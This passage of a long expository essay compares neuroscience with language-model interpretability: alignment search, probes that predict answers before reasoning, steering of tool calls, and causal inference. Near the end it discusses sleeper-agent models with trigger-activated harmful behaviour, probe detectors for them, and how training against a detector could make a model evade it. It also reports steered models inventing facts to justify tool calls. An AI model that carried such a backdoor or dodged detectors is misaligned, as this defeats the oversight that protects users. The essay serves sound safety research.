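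Zhang and colleagues took this precaution when they tried to restore Chameleon-7B's performance after the ablation. In this run, removing the direction at layer 5 had lowered navigation accuracy from 47.2% to 34.0%. Adding it back at the next layer, by half a standard deviation of its normal variation, raised accuracy by 8 points. Random directions of the same size raised it by 6.8 points on average, so the gain is weak evidence that the direction carries what was missing. The researchers concluded that the model could partly recover, but not that it needed this direction to do so.

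Interchange interventions can also mislead, even though they insert values from real inputs. Makelov and colleagues show this with a network that has three internal units and outputs the number it receives. Suppose a researcher runs it on the input 1, then takes the direction that weights units 1 and 2 equally and replaces the value along it with the value from the input 5.

| | On input 1 | On input 5 | Weight in the output | On input 1 after the exchange |
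|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Unit 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Unit 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Output | 1 | 5 | | 5 |

The output changes to 5, as if the direction carried the input. But unit 1 has no effect on the output, and unit 2 is always 0 in normal operation, so the signal normally travels only through unit 3. The exchange changes the output because unit 1 differs between the inputs, and the chosen direction turns that difference into activity in unit 2. Makelov and colleagues call unit 2 a dormant pathway.

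A researcher could detect the problem by noticing that unit 2 had taken a value it never normally has. Checking the size of the change along the direction would not reveal the problem, because the inserted value came from a real input. She could also drop unit 1 from the direction, since it cannot affect the output, and exchange unit 2 alone. The output would then stay the same, because unit 2 has the same value on both inputs.

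The effect may not be an illusion, because units 1 and 2 can also be described as carrying two signals that normally cancel out. For an input x, the direction that weights the units equally contributes +x to the output, and the direction that weights them oppositely contributes −x. On that description, the exchange did change a contributing cause, whose effect another cause usually cancels. Makelov and colleagues accept that the two descriptions are equivalent in such a small network, but they think it implausible that a large model contains such cancelling pairs wherever a search can find a direction of this kind.

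They found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. When a sentence says that Mary and John went to a shop and stops at "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier research had found that it does so partly by tracking which name came first, and that the neurons in layer 8 contribute almost nothing to this. Alignment search still found a direction among those neurons that seemed to carry the order of the names. Swapping the value along this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7% on average, but changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases.

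Two controls revealed the problem. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that cannot affect later layers, the reduction fell to 13.5%. When they exchanged the activations of all the neurons in the layer, the preference for the right name grew slightly stronger. A direction in the layer's running total passed the equivalent tests. Exchanging the value along this direction reduced the preference by 140.7%, so on average the model came to prefer the wrong name. The reduction was still 127.5% without the part of the direction that the main name-copying components cannot read, and 123.6% when the researchers exchanged the whole running total.

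Makelov and colleagues tested the layer 8 direction on names, objects, places and sentence patterns not used in the search, but these tests did not reveal the problem with it. A dormant pathway can work just as well on new sentences as on old ones. Tests on new inputs are still necessary, because the search can overfit when it uses only a few names.

### Effects that the model hides

An ablation may also have no effect even when it removes something the model normally uses. Makelov and colleagues cite research in which parts of a language model that are usually inactive on a task took over when researchers disabled another part. This resembles the suspected compensation for LIP in monkeys, except that a language model can compensate within a single run.

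Elazar and colleagues looked for this kind of recovery by training new probes on the layers after the one they had changed. When BERT's input included the word and they removed its part of speech from one of the first seven layers, the accuracy of later probes fell by only 6 to 13 points. The method removes only what linear probes can find, so later layers could have recovered the part of speech from information that remained. Even if the final output had barely changed, that would not have shown that BERT does not use parts of speech.

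Researchers can check for recovery in this way, remove the information from several layers at once, or hold a suspected backup at its normal value. Comparing the result with random directions would not help, because that control tests whether any disturbance would produce the same effect, and here there is no effect.

A null result can also come from testing the wrong direction. In Chameleon-30B, a larger version of Chameleon-7B, Zhang and colleagues at first found no selective effect in any of 19 combinations of layers and intervention strengths. They had calculated the direction without passing actual images through the model. When they recalculated it from real photographs and removed it from the middle layers, navigation accuracy fell from 57.6% to 24.0%, while logic accuracy barely changed (55.6% to 55.2%).

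### Maps that can fit any algorithm

A network might store a variable in a more complicated form than a value along a direction. To allow for this, researchers could let alignment search use nonlinear maps between the activations and the variable. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, unrestricted maps can align any network with any algorithm that gives the same outputs.

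Two of those assumptions help explain why. Different inputs must produce different activations, and for each possible output, some setting of the activations must produce it. A sufficiently flexible map can then identify the input from the activations, work out the value of the algorithm's variable, and, after an exchange, choose activations that lead to the answer the algorithm requires. The map itself carries out the algorithm, much as a flexible probe can learn random labels that the network never computed.

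Sutter and colleagues also showed this in experiments. Their maps reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on the task with Mary and John in untrained language models with random weights. The maps also matched the task's algorithm to small trained models that could not do the task.

Testing on new inputs is a weak safeguard here, because a map that truly fits the algorithm will pass. Repeating the search on a network with random weights is a better test, because success there cannot reflect anything the network has learned. Limiting the search to straight directions avoids the general result, but it assumes that the network stores information that way, and there is evidence that some networks do not always do so. This limit also does not rule out dormant pathways. Makelov and colleagues replaced the weights of GPT-2's layer 8 neurons with random numbers and still found a straight direction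 that changed the model's answers, more strongly than before.

Sutter and colleagues found that as training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect score. So if a trained network matches an algorithm under a simple map, and an untrained one needs a complicated map, that is some evidence that training produced the match. But they found no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow.

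## Whether language models decide before they reason

Libet found that the RP began before people felt the wish to move. Similarly, a probe can often predict a language model's final answer before the model has written the reasoning that seems to produce it. Unlike Libet, researchers studying a model can rerun it from exactly the same state and change its activations along the way. But the early signal is less surprising in a model. Libet's subjects had no reason to prefer one moment to another, whereas a model has read the whole question by the time it starts to reason, and many questions are easy enough to answer at once.

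### Steering the answer

Cox and colleagues asked their five models whether sentences contained anachronisms (such as a soldier at Iwo Jima speaking into an iPhone), whether actions were socially acceptable, whether sentences about sport were plausible, and whether conclusions followed from a few clues about the order of some objects. The table gives the range of AUCs at the colon and the models' average accuracy with and without a chain of thought.

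| Task | Probe AUC | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 78% | 80% |
| Social acceptability | 0.993–0.998 | 86% | 86% |
| Sport | 0.808–0.961 | 72% | 82% |
| Logic | 0.688–0.878 | 69% | 78% |

The probes were nearly perfect on the two tasks where reasoning made almost no difference. Cox and colleagues suggest that the probes did badly on logic because the models work out those answers while reasoning. This is plausible but can't be the whole explanation, because reasoning helped about as much on sport as on logic, yet the probes did much better on sport. The best probe on logic was also the one for Gemma 2 9B, the model that gained most from reasoning on that task (24 percentage points).

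To test whether the probe's direction affects the answer, the researchers added multiples of it to the activations at every token after the colon. They used questions the model had answered correctly and pushed it towards the wrong answer. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, summarises the result by saying that the answer flipped in over half of cases. But on a question with two possible answers, a model disrupted so badly that it guesses will also flip its answer about half the time. Random perpendicular directions of the same size did flip nearly 50% of answers at high strengths. The better evidence is that the probe's direction flipped more answers than random directions in every model and task, and by a wide margin in the two largest models.

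The steered models often wrote reasoning that matched their new answers. In one response, the model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and drew the wrong conclusion from that. Other responses contradicted their own correct premises. In one of these, the model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit, then called the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible. Cox and colleagues argue that such cases show steering can change the answer without acting through the reasoning. But they kept steering while the model wrote its final answer, so they may have just pushed it towards the word "yes" or "no" at the end. They acknowledge this and do not claim to have altered an earlier commitment.

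The researchers also left the activations at the colon unchanged. The experiment therefore shows that a direction found at the colon can change the answer when researchers add it later, but not that activity at the colon normally does so.

The direction's meaning is also uncertain. When the researchers translated it into the words it makes more likely, they mostly found general concepts, such as "impossible" for the anachronism task. The probe may therefore detect the model's assessment of the sentence rather than a decision about what to answer. The two are closely related, but an assessment can come before a decision. For example, someone who notices that a coin is dated "50 BC" has good evidence that it is fake before anyone asks whether it is.

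Cox and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model, meaning one trained to reason at length before answering. The AUC at the colon was above 0.9 only for anachronisms. Steering hardly changed the model's answers on any task, even anachronisms, where the direction predicted them well. The researchers suggest that reasoning models may depend more on what they write in the chain of thought.

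### Deciding to use a tool

Esakkiraja and colleagues steered reasoning models. They gave Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B a user's request and a list of tools, and recorded whether the model called one. Just before the first word of reasoning, a probe predicted this choice with an AUC above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks. Probes did worse when the reasoning was about 5% complete, but were almost perfect by the end. Each position had its own probe, so the drop was not caused by testing a probe at a position it wasn't trained on. The probes' predictions before and after the reasoning agreed more than 80% of the time.

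Esakkiraja and colleagues then steered the models towards or away from calling a tool. This flipped 7% to 79% of choices, depending on the model and benchmark. In GLM-Z1-9B, the strongest steering towards a call flipped 79% of choices on one benchmark but only 21% on the other. Steering along a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none, so the effect was specific to the tool-call direction.

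In one example, the user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", but its only tool changed the volume. Without steering, the model wrote that it could not play music. With steering, it mentioned the same problem, then wrote that "the correct action is to set the volume to 100", and did so. Two other language models classified how the steered responses differed from the originals. On one benchmark, they agreed on how to classify 58 cases where steering made Qwen3-4B call a tool. In 53 of these, Qwen3-4B invented facts or intentions to support the call. On the other benchmark, it did so in 21 of 38 such cases. In another 16, it acknowledged an obstacle and then dismissed it, as in the "Baby Shark" example. When steered away from a call, the model more often hesitated at length.

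Esakkiraja and colleagues take this as evidence that the reasoning justifies a choice the model has already made. In the "Baby Shark" example, however, steering could also have changed the reasoning, which then led to the call. The researchers steered the model throughout its response, so they cannot tell which explanation is right. They could test this by giving the steered reasoning to an unsteered copy of the model. If that copy also called the tool, the written reasoning would be enough to produce the choice.

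Steering near the end of a response might also just make the model write a particular word. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) studied how 12 models choose between tools. Adding the difference between two tools' average activations switched the choice in 77 to 100% of cases. Almost all of the effect came from the direction that makes the model write the first token of the new tool's name, and the rest of the call then matched that name. The study tested which tool a model calls, not whether it calls one, but it shows that an effect on the next word can easily be mistaken for an effect on a decision.

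### Easy questions and hard ones

Whether a model has an answer early seems to depend on the difficulty of the question. In Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* (2026), Siddharth Boppana and colleagues compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer while it was still reasoning. They trained probes on its activations, interrupted it and made it answer at once, and asked another language model to guess the answer from the reasoning so far. They mainly studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B.

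On MMLU, a set of fairly easy multiple-choice questions that mostly test recall, the probes and the forced answers often predicted the final answer from the start of the reasoning. The language model that read the text needed more of the reasoning to predict the answer. On GPQA-Diamond, which has harder science questions, all three methods started with low accuracy and improved together. Boppana and colleagues call the reasoning on easy questions "performative", meaning that it does not match the model's apparent internal state, not that the model is deceiving anyone.

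They also stopped the reasoning once the probe was confident and used the probe's answer.

| | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning saved on MMLU | 68% | 61% |
| Share of original accuracy kept on MMLU | 97% | 95% |
| Reasoning saved on GPQA-Diamond | 33% | 26% |
| Share of original accuracy kept on GPQA-Diamond | 101% | 98% |

The conference abstract of *Reasoning Theater* reports token savings of up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond. These savings are weak evidence that the model had already decided, because the probe gives the answer, not the model. As with a brain–machine interface, reading out the information shows that it is present, but not that the system would have used it.

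The probes may also have partly computed the answers themselves instead of just reading them from the model's activations. Linear probes that read a single token were right only 31.85% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The successful probes combined activations from many tokens and averaged 88% accuracy on MMLU. The forced answers reduce this concern because the model itself produces them.

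Forced answers can also be used to measure how often a model's answer changes during reasoning. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) interrupted Qwen models after every sentence of reasoning and made them answer. Qwen3-4B's forced answer changed on only 32% of questions, and the model wrote 760 more tokens on average after the last change. When the task was to select a tool, the forced answer almost never changed. On multiple-choice and numerical questions, however, it also switched and quickly switched back about three times per chain of thought. Datta and colleagues treat these brief switches as noise, but the switches show that a single forced answer may not reflect a stable choice.

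Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, studied questions where reasoning matters. They excluded questions the model already answered correctly without reasoning, and kept only cases where reasoning substantially raised its confidence. Confidence in the final answer usually rose abruptly. In GPT-OSS 20B, the largest rise after a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the next largest. The researchers call the sentence with the largest rise the commitment boundary. It came after 13 to 23% of the reasoning in a Gemma model and 43 to 68% in GPT-OSS 20B.

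They describe the reasoning after the boundary as epiphenomenal, meaning that it has little or no effect on the answer. To test this, they changed some of the numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's solutions to competition maths problems. Changing 20% of the numbers before the boundary left 61% of answers intact, compared with 95% when they changed 20% of the numbers after it. The comparison is uneven, though, because the model could still read all the correct earlier numbers when they changed the later ones, but when they changed the earlier numbers, they also removed everything after the boundary.

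Changing half of the later numbers altered 28% of the answers. The later reasoning can therefore affect a model's answer, even if leaving it out would have made no difference.

### The next word or the final answer

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, raise a more basic problem with probes during reasoning. A model that compares several candidates has to write their names, and just before it writes one, its activations must contain the information needed to produce that name. A probe that seems to detect the model's decision might therefore be detecting the next word the model will write.

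To separate these, Han and colleagues studied moments when the next candidate the model would name differed from its final choice. In their artificial task, the model applies rules to find the right candidate among several. Each candidate appears once in the question, in the same role and at a random position, so surface features don't reveal the answer. From responses that ended in the correct answer, the researchers took the token just before the first mention of a wrong candidate, provided the model had not yet named the right one. They then trained two probes of the same design on the activations at that token, one to predict the next candidate named and the other to predict the final answer.

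| Model | Next candidate named | Chance | Final answer | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.966 | 0.234 | 0.221 | 0.186 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.867 | 0.244 | 0.240 | 0.192 |

In Qwen3.5-4B, the probe identified the wrong candidate that the model was about to name 96.6% of the time, but its accuracy on the final answer was close to chance. (Chance is higher for the next candidate because a probe could improve its guesses just by learning that the right answer never comes next.)

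The final answer became readable when the model was about to write it. The probe was right 18% of the time sixteen tokens before the answer appeared in the model's conclusion, 39% four tokens before, and 86% one token before, but only 39% two tokens after. This fall suggests that the rise did not show the model making its decision, because a decision should not become harder to read as soon as the model has written the answer.

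Han and colleagues tested whether their probe could have detected a weak signal about the final answer by adding the right candidate's representation to the activations at different strengths. Even at a thirtieth of full strength, the probe's accuracy was 24.9%, compared with 22.1% on the unaltered activations. Any signal about the final answer in that form must therefore have been very weak, though the model could have represented the answer in some other form.

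This is a serious problem for anyone who treats a successful probe midway through reasoning as a sign of a decision. It is less of a problem for the results at the colon, where the model is about to begin its reasoning, not write its answer. A probe there could still benefit if the reasoning tends to open differently before a yes than before a no. We also should not expect an early decision in Han and colleagues' task. Before the reasoning, the probe predicted the final answer with 17.8% accuracy, which is at chance. Qwen3.5-4B got 98.7% of the questions right after reasoning, so it probably worked out the answer as it went.

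Their follow-up shows that the next word does not always dominate. They tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions, at points in its reasoning where the next option it mentioned was not its final answer. This time they used a probe that could read all the reasoning so far. It beat its baseline by 23 percentage points for the next option and by 63 points for the final answer. On questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct one 12%, so it was tracking the model's answer rather than solving the questions. It also predicted the final answer well before the model had mentioned any option.

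The two experiments differ in model, task, positions and type of probe, so we cannot tell which difference reversed the result. Han and colleagues tried to find out by testing two models on both tasks with the same method, but the probes for the next candidate did not train reliably on the artificial task. They rightly treat this as a failure of the probes, not as evidence that the information was missing.

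Their attempt to establish causation also failed. They planned to steer the model with the probe, but first tested whether the method could change an answer when applied at the point where the model writes it. It changed none of 400 answers. A steering experiment that fails this test cannot show whether the activity affects the answer, so they drew no conclusion from it.

The researchers then replaced the model's activations just before it named one candidate with those from just before it named another. The model named the second candidate 70% of the time, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. Yet the final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% with no replacement. The activity before a mention therefore strongly affects which candidate the model names, but seems to have little effect on the final answer. The experiment does not show that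 this activity plays no role in the final answer, because it was exploratory and the model could still use the rest of the text after a change at one token.

### Leaning and commitment

If commitment means that the answer will follow unless something unusual intervenes, a high AUC at the colon is better evidence of commitment than it may seem. Suppose a model answers yes on 95% of runs for half the questions and on 5% of runs for the other half. Even a probe that perfectly separates the two halves will have an AUC of only 0.95, because the model's answers vary between runs. Cox and colleagues let the answers vary in this way, and their AUCs were about 0.99 or higher on anachronisms and social acceptability. On those questions, the answer must usually have been settled, meaning that running the model again would seldom change it.

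But an outcome can be fixed before it has been worked out, just as the product of two numbers is fixed before a calculator multiplies them. If a model's reasoning is certain to lead to a particular answer, a probe could predict that answer from features of the question. To conclude that the model has already decided, we also need to know whether it still needs the reasoning to reach that answer.

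Cox and colleagues tested this by replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, this changed at most 20% of the answers. One exception was Gemma 2 9B on sport, where the AUC was 0.956 but 52% of the answers changed. These answers seem to have been predictable before the model had worked them out. The ellipsis might also have confused the model, since it got 78% of these questions right when the researchers asked for an answer without reasoning.

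When the researchers instead inserted reasoning that pointed to the wrong answer, the models changed 52 to 78% of their answers about anachronisms. Cox and colleagues describe the early answers as "held defeasibly". This is compatible with the models having committed to those answers, because inserting someone else's false reasoning is an unusual intervention, like the red light that can stop a person who has already prepared to move.

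Even the ellipsis test does not show that the model uses the activity at the colon. If the question is easy, the model may work the answer out again from the question when it has to write it, in which case it would need neither the reasoning nor the early activity.

Other studies have found activity that predicts an answer without committing the model to it. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as an expert's supposed opinion. Before the model began reasoning, a probe could predict whether it would change its answer to follow the hint, about as well as another language model that read the full reasoning. By the end of the reasoning, probes could also identify which option the hint had favoured, with accuracy above 86% in two of the three models. This worked even when the model had rejected the hint,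 so an option can be easy to read from the activations without being the model's choice.

Jo gives a small example of a leaning the model may have overcome. Jo asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there, but the model nearly always recommended walking. Jo used a second language model, trained to answer questions about activations, to read the first model's state just before it gave its recommendation. In five of six runs where the first model went on to say "drive", the reading was "walk". The reading was "walk" only 17% of the time on unrelated text, so the second model was not just answering "walk" regardless of its input. The result is very preliminary, because there were only six runs and the method failed when Jo worded the question differently.

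Stopping a model at many points and letting it continue several times from each is a more direct way to test whether it is only leaning toward an answer or has committed to one. In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama-3.2 3B. At each token of a chain of thought, they tried other likely tokens, let the model finish, and counted how often it reached each answer. They also measured how much steering the model from that point raised the chance of an answer they had chosen.

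In Zur and colleagues' main example, the model had to work out the profit or loss on a book. The correct answer was a 3% profit, but once the model wrote the word "loss", it nearly always answered "3% loss". Until then, it could still give either answer. Steering towards the correct answer worked fairly well before that word and almost never after it. Across the tokens, the success of steering correlated with how likely the model already was to give the answer it was steered towards (0.57 in this example and 0.64 on average over four examples). Zur and colleagues conclude that steering works best while the model could still give a different answer.

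We would expect this if the model became committed at that word. But the model then continued from text that included the word "loss", so the commitment may have come from the text rather than from a hidden decision. In this example, the written reasoning seems to have settled the answer rather than justified one already settled. We can't infer from the four examples how common this is, since the researchers chose questions on which the model was unsure.

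Zur and colleagues also tested how much of the prediction came from the text. They trained probes to predict the probabilities of Llama's possible answers from its own activations, and from those of Gemma-2 2B when it read the same text. The Llama probe had an error of 0.11 and the Gemma probe had an error of 0.19, compared with 0.85 for always betting on the most likely answer. Most of what a probe could predict about Llama's answer could therefore be predicted from a different model that only read Llama's reasoning. Using Llama's own activations improved the prediction, but by much less than the success of its probe alone would suggest.

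Researchers could combine these methods to test for a decision at the colon. They would rerun the model from the colon to find pairs of questions that almost always lead to opposite answers. They would then swap the activity along the probe's direction between the two questions, at the colon only, and let the model reason and answer. If the answers switched too, the activity at the colon would help to produce them. Researchers could then give the resulting reasoning to an unaltered copy of the model to see whether the effect had passed through the text. If the answers did not change, they would still have to check whether the model had recovered them by reading the question again.

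## Whether prediction alone can ever establish causal use

Researchers who fit a decoder to records of some activity, N, and some action, M, learn only how often each combination of N and M occurs, no matter how many records they collect. Statisticians call this the joint distribution. Every joint distribution fits at least two causal structures in which the same intervention would have different effects.

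When N predicts M, the records alone can't establish that N causes M, because two different systems could produce identical records. In the first, N occurs with its usual frequency, and M then follows with the probability recorded for that value of N. In the second, a hidden state sets both N and M, producing each combination as often as it appears in the records. Forcing N to occur changes the probability of M in the first system but not in the second, as in the earlier example where N predicted M 82% of the time. Even if N and M look unrelated, N might make M more likely while a hidden state that accompanies N makes M less likely by the same amount.

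Ibeling and Icard (2021) prove in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* that, without further assumptions, observation never determines what every intervention would do. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, quote the adage "no causes-in, no causes-out" and add that neither more data nor more computing time helps. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) measures the missing information in one family of systems with n variables. A fixed-length description can cover what an observer would see, but describing what interventions would do takes a number of bits that grows with n².

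Perfect accuracy makes it harder to tell whether activity N causes action M. Suppose N and M always occur together, either because N produces M or because a state C produces both. If the prediction were imperfect, a researcher who recorded C could look for cases where C was present without N and check whether M still occurred. If N and C always occur together, there are no such cases.

Prediction is still some evidence of causation. Suppose a researcher initially thinks there is a 10% chance that N causes M, a 10% chance that something else causes both, and an 80% chance that they are unrelated. She then finds that N predicts M very well, which all but rules out their being unrelated. Her finding was equally likely under the other two hypotheses, so each now has a probability of about 50%. Her confidence that N causes M has risen fivefold, but more records of the same kind will not raise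 it above 50%.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, apply the argument to models that refuse harmful requests. A probe that predicts refusal from a layer's activations shows that refusal can be decoded from that layer, but not that the layer computes it, because an earlier concept might affect both the activations and the refusal.

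A simple decoder can show that information is usable, but not that the system uses it. *Use and usability* (2026) describes a common justification for linear decoders, which is that if a weighted sum can extract some information, the next layer or brain area could probably extract it too. When Katz and colleagues silenced LIP neurons that carried a very usable signal about monkeys' choices, the monkeys judged motion about as well as before.

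### Adding the order of events

Activity that comes before a movement cannot be an effect of it, which rules out one causal structure. Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015), in *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, worked out which structures remain possible. One of their examples uses earlier brain activity to predict which side of the body a person will move. They ask whether each recorded feature varies with the response when considered alone, and whether it improves a decoder that already has all the other features.

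| Varies with the response | Improves the decoder | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | It may be a cause, or may share a hidden cause with the response |
| Yes | No | It is not a direct cause, though it may act through another recorded feature |
| No | Yes | It is not a cause, but helps the decoder interpret other features |
| No | No | It is not a cause |

Every row is negative or undecided. Even the negative rows depend on the assumption that effects never cancel out exactly. The heartbeat channel that Haufe and colleagues described belongs in the third row because it contained no brain signal but helped the decoder remove interference.

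An experimenter can assign stimuli at random, so if a feature then varies with the stimulus, the stimulus must have caused the variation. Researchers can show this way that a prompt affects a model's activations, or that a predictable sound enlarges the RP. They cannot assign a person's spontaneous movements at random, and even if they could, they would learn only what the movements cause.

Some methods recover causal structure from records alone. Ibeling and Icard mention one that works when each variable is a linear function of its causes plus noise that does not follow a bell curve. But it also requires that no hidden state affects two of the variables, which is the point in dispute about the RP.

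### Natural experiments

Random variation can sometimes stand in for an experiment. Lepperød, Stöber and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring causal connectivity from pairwise recordings and optogenetics*, explain how this could show whether one neuron drives another. Suppose a stimulus arrives at random times and raises the first neuron's chance of firing from 20% to 30%. If the second neuron's chance rises by 5 percentage points, the estimated effect of one spike in the first neuron is

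0.05 / (0.30 − 0.20) = 0.5.

The stimulus adds a spike only about a tenth of the time, so without the division, the estimate would be about ten times too small.

Economists call such a stimulus an instrumental variable. It must affect the first neuron, affect the second only through the first, and share no causes with the second. Light that activates neurons usually fails the second condition because it reaches many neurons at once. Lepperød and colleagues therefore use the brief period after a spike when a neuron cannot fire again. Whether a light pulse arrives during this period is close to random. In a simulation, they shone light on neurons A and B, but only B drove neuron C. A standard correlation method attributed C's activity to A as well as B. Their method, which also corrects for differences in activity before the pulse, distinguished A from B.

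Neither breathing nor predictable sounds give a good test of whether the readiness potential (RP) causes people to press. Breathing varies naturally, but the corrected analysis found no good evidence that it changes the RP. Predictable sounds do change the RP, but they might also affect when people press in ways that don't involve it.

A language model that draws its tokens at random provides a better natural experiment. Its hidden activity affects the probability of each token, but not the random number that picks one. If a model writes "loss" on some runs and "profit" on others after exactly the same text, a consistent difference in the final answers is an effect of which word it wrote. The comparison can't show whether the hidden activity just before the word affected the answers, because that activity was the same on every run.

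In each of these cases, the conclusion depends on knowing where the randomness came from. We can trust the random number because we know engineers wrote the program that produces it, and we couldn't learn that from any record of N and M.

### Reading the answer off the weights

Bareinboim and colleagues accept that anyone who knows a system's mechanisms can calculate its causal facts. A network's weights are known, so no intervention is needed. Suppose two tiny networks each receive a number x and compute the activations *a*₁ = 2x and *a*₂ = x. The first outputs *a*₁ + *a*₂ and the second outputs 3(*a*₁ − *a*₂), so both always output 3x.

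| | *a*₁ | *a*₂ | *a*₁ − *a*₂ | Output of first network | Output of second network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| x = 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| x = 1, with *a*₁ raised by 1 and *a*₂ lowered by 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 9 |

A probe that uses the difference *a*₁ − *a*₂ predicts both networks' outputs perfectly, but only the second network uses that difference. The first network's weights prove that it does not, because raising *a*₁ by any amount t and lowering *a*₂ by t changes the output by t − t = 0, whatever x is. More generally, if a network's output is r·a and v is a direction with r·v = 0, then r·(a + tv) = r·a for every t, so the network does not use v.

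So experiments are not the only way to establish or refute causal use. But the example gives no reason to think that prediction can do so, because the two networks have identical activations and outputs on every ordinary input and differ only in their weights.

Such proofs are rarely available for a whole language model, because many later components read the running total, and together they probably read almost every direction at least slightly. A proof is more feasible for a single component. Makelov and colleagues, for example, calculated which part of their misleading direction could not reach later layers. For most other questions, researchers use the weights by changing an activation and running the network, which is an intervention.

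A wiring diagram is much less informative than a neural network's weights. Neuroscientists have mapped the connections in a fly's brain, but *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* proposes to estimate the neurons' effects by perturbing them with light and treating the perturbation as an instrumental variable. The map provides a first guess at those effects, which greatly reduces the data needed if it is good and can be corrected with enough data if it is wrong.

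### What prediction is good for

A decoder is more useful for challenging a causal claim than for supporting one, because a clear case of a movement without the signal refutes the claim that the signal is necessary. But a decoder may miss a signal that is present. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) proves that a representation can contain some information about a state even when no readout can recover the state accurately. Barez and colleagues therefore warn against concluding from a probe's low accuracy that a property is absent.

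Prediction can also suggest where to intervene. In the Llama-2-7B experiment by Emneby and colleagues, the best regularised probe was 26 degrees from the direction that alignment search had found. Two random directions among 4,096 activations are almost always between 87 and 93 degrees apart, so the probe was much closer than expected by chance, although the researchers had used interventions to select it. But when they searched among the 100 principal directions to which the unregularised probe gave most weight, they found none that affected the model's output.

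A detector used only for warning does not have to read a direction that the model uses, just as a barometer can predict a storm without causing it. Barez and colleagues describe using a probe on a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally until a trigger in the prompt, such as the year 2024, sets off harmful behaviour. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues built a detector for one from contrasting prompts, such as a pair in which the assistant says yes or no when asked if it is doing something dangerous. The prompts contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour, yet the detector identified triggered cases with an AUC above 0.99.

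As with signals before a movement, most alarms may still be false if the event is rare. If one request in 10,000 triggers harmful behaviour, and a detector catches 99% of those requests but also flags 1% of harmless ones, only about 1% of its alarms will be correct. Such a detector is suitable for choosing which requests to examine more closely. Barez and colleagues list this among the proper uses of probes, but advise against using probes to judge whether a model is safe.

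A detector can also fail when the inputs change. Tiwari and colleagues cite research in which highly accurate probes relied on the format of the task, and such probes may stop working if the task is rephrased. A causal link would offer some protection. In the 82% example, suppose a new kind of input also switches N on, regardless of the hidden state. If the hidden state drives both N and M, the share of alarms followed by M will fall towards 50%. If N drives M, the share will stay at 82%, as long as the new input does not affect M in some other way.

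Training a model to avoid triggering a detector is even riskier. In the first tiny network, training could change both activations to 1.5x. The output would still be 3x, but the difference between the activations would always be zero, so a detector that read their difference would detect nothing. In the second network, a difference of zero would force the output to zero, unless training also changed how the network computed its output. A detector is therefore harder to evade when it reads something the network causally uses, but a model that can produce the same behaviour another way could still evade it.

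### Brains and networks compared

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that neuroscientists and researchers who study neural networks face many of the same problems of inference. But brains and neural networks differ enough that some lessons from one do not apply to the other.

The most obvious difference between brains and neural networks is access. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* points out that researchers can record every neuron in a network on millions of inputs, without noise, and can return to the same neurons. Fried and colleagues recorded about a thousand units, while the human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so an unrecorded state could always be driving both the RP and the movement. In a network, researchers can read anything that might be a common cause.

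Even researchers who can record every activation need interventions or the model's weights to establish causal use. In the usual setup, the prompt determines every activation at the colon. Each feature therefore has only one value for a given prompt, and recordings cannot show what the model would do with that prompt if the value were different.

Brains are noisier than neural networks, which is partly an advantage. Because a monkey's choices vary even when the motion is identical, Katz and colleagues could relate activity to choice while holding the stimulus fixed. This rules out the stimulus as a common cause but not other common causes, since the variation in one brain area may come from another. Noise also means neuroscientists must average the readiness potential over many movements, whereas researchers can apply a probe to a single prompt.

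Exact repetition matters because an experiment that compares averages can miss a causal effect. Ibeling and Icard give an example that amounts to tossing two fair coins. The first coin decides whether N occurs, and the second decides whether M will match N or do the opposite. M occurs half the time whether we force N to occur or prevent it, so the experiment will find no effect, even though changing N would have changed M on every occasion.

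A neuroscientist could miss an effect on a single trial because, as Lepperød and colleagues note, nobody can observe the same trial both with and without a treatment. A researcher with a language model can run the same prompt twice with the same random numbers, change one activation in the second run, and see whether the answer changes. Joshi and colleagues consider claims about single cases largely unverifiable, which seems too pessimistic when the change is a specific edit to the activations. Their view seems fairer when someone describes the change by its meaning, as in "if the model had regarded this request as harmful", because we may not know which edit would produce exactly that change.

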